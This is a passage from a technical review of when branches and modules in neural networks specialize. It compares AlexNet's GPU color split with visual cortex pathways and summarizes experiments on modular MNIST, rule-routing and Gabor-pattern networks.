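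The spatial rule stands in for the need to limit long connections, since neurons with similar responses probably need to exchange more information. It also allows gradual transitions, whereas AlexNet's split ignores distance within each half. Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut, in *A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex*, penalized long connections and describe the resulting organization as "highly specialized but not fully modular".

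Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2024), in *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways and their alignment to neural networks*, observe that standard linear comparisons fit networks to all three streams about equally well. A more selective measure, which compares a few characteristic response patterns, finds a closer match with the ventral stream. A network can therefore predict responses in every stream without reproducing what makes the streams different. Finzi and colleagues found that their network also reproduces the streams' spatial separation, which is stronger evidence of a match to the brain than its predictions alone.

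*Diverse Perceptual Representations Across Visual Pathways Emerge from A Single Objective* partly agrees with both Bakhtiari and Finzi. It reports that networks trained to understand how the world changes learn to recognize both objects and motion. But it describes the corresponding organization in the brain as continuous and widely distributed, which fits a spatial rule better than two fully separate branches.

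### AlexNet's color split and the stripes of area V2

In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues compare AlexNet's color split with area V2, an early stage of the primate visual cortex. Some stripes in V2 respond to orientation or brightness, and others contain color-selective neurons. Voss and colleagues credit the analogy to Patrick Mineault, also one of Bakhtiari's co-authors, and say they lack expertise in neuroscience and are unsure how useful it is.

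The properties on each side do correspond, since AlexNet's gray kernels are mostly oriented and its color kernels mostly aren't. But the stripes alternate across a single area, so their layout looks more like the clusters in a network with a spatial rule than AlexNet's two halves on separate GPUs.

Garg and colleagues reported in 2019 that many neurons in the primary visual cortex, which sends signals to V2, respond to edges of a particular color and orientation. Unlike AlexNet's first layer, then, the brain's first cortical stage doesn't separate color from orientation. In this respect, the color patterns from independent component analysis resemble the neurons more than AlexNet's kernels do. V2 could still sort the mixed signals into separate stripes.

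In a comment published with *Branch Specialization*, the neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes write that Voss and colleagues found robust specialization without complex rules for each branch, whereas many neuroscientists would expect each area of the cortex to need its own developmental mechanism. Nolan and Hawes conclude that the mechanisms that first separate pathways may be critical. They suggest altering branches in a network and comparing the effects with those of switching groups of neurons on or off in animals.

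The two-branch video networks are a better example for Nolan and Hawes's argument than InceptionV1, because the branches have the same design and their division resembles the ventral and dorsal streams that Nolan and Hawes mention. These networks support the idea that separating branches can make them specialize without rules for each one, provided the training task suits it.

Two-branch video networks don't explain why the brain's visual streams have the same roles in every healthy animal, because the networks' branches can swap roles when training starts from different random weights. Something in the brain must therefore favor one pathway for motion. The pretraining experiments suggest that an early advantage in one pathway could be enough to fix the roles.

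## Separate modules that do not specialize

Two parts of a network can be almost completely separate and still perform much the same function. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) varied the number of connections between the two modules of a network and measured how much the modules divided a task between them. A module is like a branch, except that it may keep some connections to the other module.

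### Two modules and two digits

The network receives two handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. It has to name one of them if both are odd or both are even, and the other otherwise. In the main experiment, each module receives one digit and has its own output, and the module with the highest score gives the answer. The 25 neurons in each module exchange signals over two to five time steps, during which the modules can also communicate.

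This task is easy to divide because each module can recognize its own digit and needs only one bit of information from the other, namely whether the other digit is odd or even.

With 25 neurons per module, 625 connections are possible in each direction. If a fraction p of them exists, then

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

where Q is a common measure of how modular a network's wiring is. It is 0 when every possible connection exists and 0.5 when the modules have no connections between them.

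Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways after training:

- For probing, they trained a new classifier to recognize each digit from the output of a single module.
- For ablation, they trained a classifier on both modules, silenced one and checked which digit became harder to recognize.
- For correlation, they compared a module's activity on pairs of inputs that had one digit in common.

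They rescaled each result so that 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect score. A module's preference is its score for the first digit minus its score for the second. The network's specialization is half the difference between the two modules' preferences. It is 1 if one module carries information only about the first digit and the other only about the second, and 0 if the modules have the same preference.

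Even an ideal division of labor would score slightly below 1 by probing. Knowing that a digit is odd leaves five possibilities, so a classifier could guess it correctly 20 percent of the time instead of 10. That accuracy rescales to 0.11, so the network's specialization would be 0.89.

### How few connections specialization requires

With Q above 0.4, which researchers usually consider very modular, the networks specialized only weakly. All three measures rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. Converting Q into numbers of connections shows how sparse this is:

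| Connections in each direction | p | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 1 | 0 |
| 69 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.498 |

The rise looks especially abrupt on this scale because reducing the connections from 69 to one changes Q by only 0.1. Béna and Goodman found the relationship clearer when they plotted specialization against p on a logarithmic scale.

In these networks, though, the inputs already force some specialization. A module that sees one digit and has no connection to the other module receives no information about the other digit. The experiment therefore shows how easily a few connections between modules remove specialization that the inputs impose. AlexNet's halves both receive the whole image, so their specialization has to develop during training.

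### Module size and related inputs

Béna and Goodman also trained networks in which both modules receive both digits, which is closer to AlexNet's design. These networks specialized much less. The size of the modules mattered most, and they began to specialize when they were too small for one to recognize both digits. When each module received only one digit, the number of connections mattered most.

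The digits also had to vary independently. The more often the two digits were the same, the less the modules specialized, because one digit then revealed a lot about the other. Photographs contain many such relationships. For example, a horse is more likely than a car to have a green background. The modules specialized more when the researchers replaced the digits with letters and gave each module letters from a different part of the alphabet, so that the modules had different shapes to learn.

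Modules also specialized more when they fed a common output layer than when they competed to give the answer. With competition, one module often made all the decisions, so it needed information about both digits. Béna and Goodman point out that deciding and supplying information are different roles, although their measures don't count this difference as specialization.

Specialization can change while a network processes a single input. In networks with many connections, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate. When the images were noisy, it kept falling at later time steps, probably because each step brought new information worth exchanging. A measurement taken before the modules communicate can therefore differ greatly from one taken afterward.

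*Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes a similar failure in a memory task with two independent channels. Two groups of units developed mixed responses unless training also minimized the mutual information between them, which measures how much one group's activity reveals about the other's.

### Modules that divide the inputs

Both halves of AlexNet process every image. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested networks that can use different modules for different inputs. In their simplest task, the input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that selects a rule:

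y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

Each rule has its own values of α and β. The network has as many modules as rules, and it takes a weighted sum of their outputs, calculating the weights for each input. It could divide the work perfectly by using one module for each rule.

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models with 2 to 32 rules, including models for tasks with sequences. They compared four designs:

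- a single undivided network
- a modular network that chose its modules using the whole input
- a modular network that chose its modules using only the rule label
- a modular network in which the researchers had assigned one module to each rule

The assigned modules performed best most of the time, and their advantage was largest with many rules. Networks that had to learn the assignment usually did only slightly better than the undivided network. They left some modules unused and gave several rules to others, much like the silent branches in Brokman and Gilboa's networks. One of the measures of this problem is

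collapse = 1 − R × (the share of the work done by the least-used module)

where R is the number of modules. Collapse is 0 if all modules do equal shares and 1 if one is never used. If the least-used of four modules does 10 percent of the work, collapse is 0.6. Both collapse and poor specialization became worse as the number of rules grew, even in networks that chose modules by the rule label alone.

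Training therefore did not find a perfect division, although the network could have represented one. The learned modules still specialized more than modules activated at random, so they count as specialized by the comparison with chance used for AlexNet. Mittal and colleagues used a stricter standard, which required exactly one module per rule.

### The conditions for complete specialization

In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024), Jarvis, Klein and colleagues worked out when linear modules can specialize completely. In one example, eight objects vary in size (large or small), shape (square or circle) and color (red or blue). The input contains these properties and the object's position, which identifies it uniquely. The network has to output some of the properties and a response unique to each object.

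A module can get an object's color from the color input or memorize the color that belongs to each position. Only the color input helps with new objects. If a module used just the three properties, training on three randomly chosen objects would be enough 57 percent of the time, and training on four would be enough 91 percent of the time. Learning the whole task requires all eight objects.

Jarvis and colleagues prove that an undivided network always uses both sources. Their model also implies how much it relies on each. With 2ⁿ objects and k copies of the position input, each of strength r, the share of the color response that comes from the color input is

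2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + k r²)

One of the simulations uses eight objects, three copies and a strength of 1. With these settings, the share from the properties is 8/11, or about 73 percent, and the other 27 percent comes from position. Giving the properties their own output module doesn't change these shares if the module still receives the position. A module specializes completely only if it receives only the properties and has to output only the properties.

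This condition is so strict partly because even the slightest influence from position counts as a failure. The researchers also chose each module's inputs and outputs, so the theory doesn't address whether a division like AlexNet's can develop by itself.

Another experiment used a convolutional network trained on images of three digits side by side, which form a number from 0 to 999. One output classified each digit separately, and the other classified the whole number as one of 1,000 classes. In the split version, each output had its own branch with half as many kernels as the undivided network. Across ten runs, only the split network's digit output reached nearly zero error on both training images and new ones.

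Here the branches divided the work usefully even though both received the whole image. Filtering the input may have been unnecessary because the images contained nothing like the position input that made memorizing easy in the linear example. But each branch had its own output from the start, whereas AlexNet's halves contribute to the same output.

### Small branched networks that do specialize

*What Matters in Branch Specialization?*, an anonymized 2021 workshop submission on the Kreiman laboratory's website, cites Voss and colleagues and describes small networks that do divide their tasks. The networks estimate two properties of striped Gabor patterns from images. Each branch receives the whole image, and the branches stay separate until a final linear layer combines them.

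In one experiment, the network estimated the angle of the stripes and the average "color", which is really brightness because the images have a single channel. One branch was convolutional and had 265,612 parameters, while the other had only fully connected layers and 89,020 parameters. The researchers trained the network on both tasks at once and then silenced each branch in turn.

| Active branches | Average error on the angle task |
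|---|---|
| Both | 0.0074 |
| Convolutional only | 0.0074 |
| Fully connected only | 0.3367 |
| Neither | 0.3367 |

Only the convolutional branch estimated the angle, while the other branch estimated the color. This happened in all ten runs, and changing the relative importance of the tasks made no difference. The researchers had expected this division because convolution suits edge detection and a fully connected layer can easily calculate an average.

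They then used two identical convolutional branches to estimate angle and size. They report that the tasks went to different branches in all five runs, although both branches sometimes helped with the angle. If each task had gone to a random branch, the chance of this would have been one in 32. The result may mean that a branch that takes on one task becomes less likely to take on the other, which the linear theories of competition don't predict.

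The reported errors leave some doubt about this result. In the manuscript, "conv 1" is the branch that matters more for size, and the angle error is 0.05 with conv 1 and 0.27 with conv 2. If "with conv 1" means that only conv 1 was active, as the label does in the manuscript's plots, the network relied mainly on conv 1 for both tasks. If it means that conv 1 was silenced, the network relied mainly on a different branch for each task. The experiment with different kinds of branch is clearer evidence.

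Alternating between tasks during training could weaken the division between branches. When the network switched tasks after every pass through the data, one branch still handled the angle task alone. When it switched every ten passes, silencing the less important branch raised the angle error from 0.08 to 0.12 and silencing the other raised it to 0.25, so both branches contributed. But even with both active, the error was more than ten times as high as when the network switched after every pass, so poor learning may explain part of the change.

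### Why AlexNet's halves can still separate

None of these studies tested AlexNet, and several differences could explain why its halves separate so regularly. Its first two layers have no connections between the GPUs, which corresponds to a p of zero and is a stricter separation than in most of Béna and Goodman's networks. The clear division by color occurs before the third layer, where the halves first exchange information.

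Restoring some of the missing connections would show how much the branches can communicate and still specialize. AlexNet's second layer lacks 12,288 connections between kernels and input channels. Restoring 11 percent of them, or about 1,400, would match the level at which Béna and Goodman found only weak specialization.

Limited capacity is a less convincing explanation. The one-GPU network that Krizhevsky and colleagues trained was only slightly less accurate than AlexNet, so one half of AlexNet could probably do much of the classification alone. The Gabor networks' convolutional branches also seem large for such simple tasks. Capacity could still matter within AlexNet's first layer, where 48 kernels per GPU have to cover many colors, orientations and stripe widths.

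The data may favor separation more in AlexNet than in the two-digit MNIST task. A module that can recognize one digit already has most of the features needed to recognize the other, but detecting color and detecting fine brightness patterns require different kernels. Béna and Goodman's result with letters suggests that such differences encourage specialization.

The studies also measure different things. Researchers classify AlexNet's kernels by what they respond to, whereas Béna and Goodman test how well each module supports a subtask. Two halves with different kernels can support the same subtasks. In Tamura's networks, first-layer branches distinguished much the same images even when one branch was gray and the other colored, so probing them for objects might reveal little specialization. Similarly, Béna and Goodman's modules could contain different features even when each reveals both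 digits.

Their formula also makes a high score hard to reach. It gives a specialization of only 0.34 for the object and motion accuracies of the two-branch video networks, although only one branch could recognize motion well.

The silencing tests on the Gabor networks measure which branch the output relies on. A silenced branch might contain information about the angle even if the final layer does not use it. Training a classifier on each branch, as Béna and Goodman did, would show whether it does.

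Most of the networks in this section are small, and many have no convolutional layers. Their results disprove the general claim that separating modules is enough to make them specialize, but the number of connections that prevents specialization in a 25-neuron module may not apply to AlexNet. Many later features can share a convolutional kernel, and photographs contain far more kinds of pattern than MNIST digits. Training methods also differ, and large training steps can spread a feature across branches. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that their simple setup might have prevented specialization.
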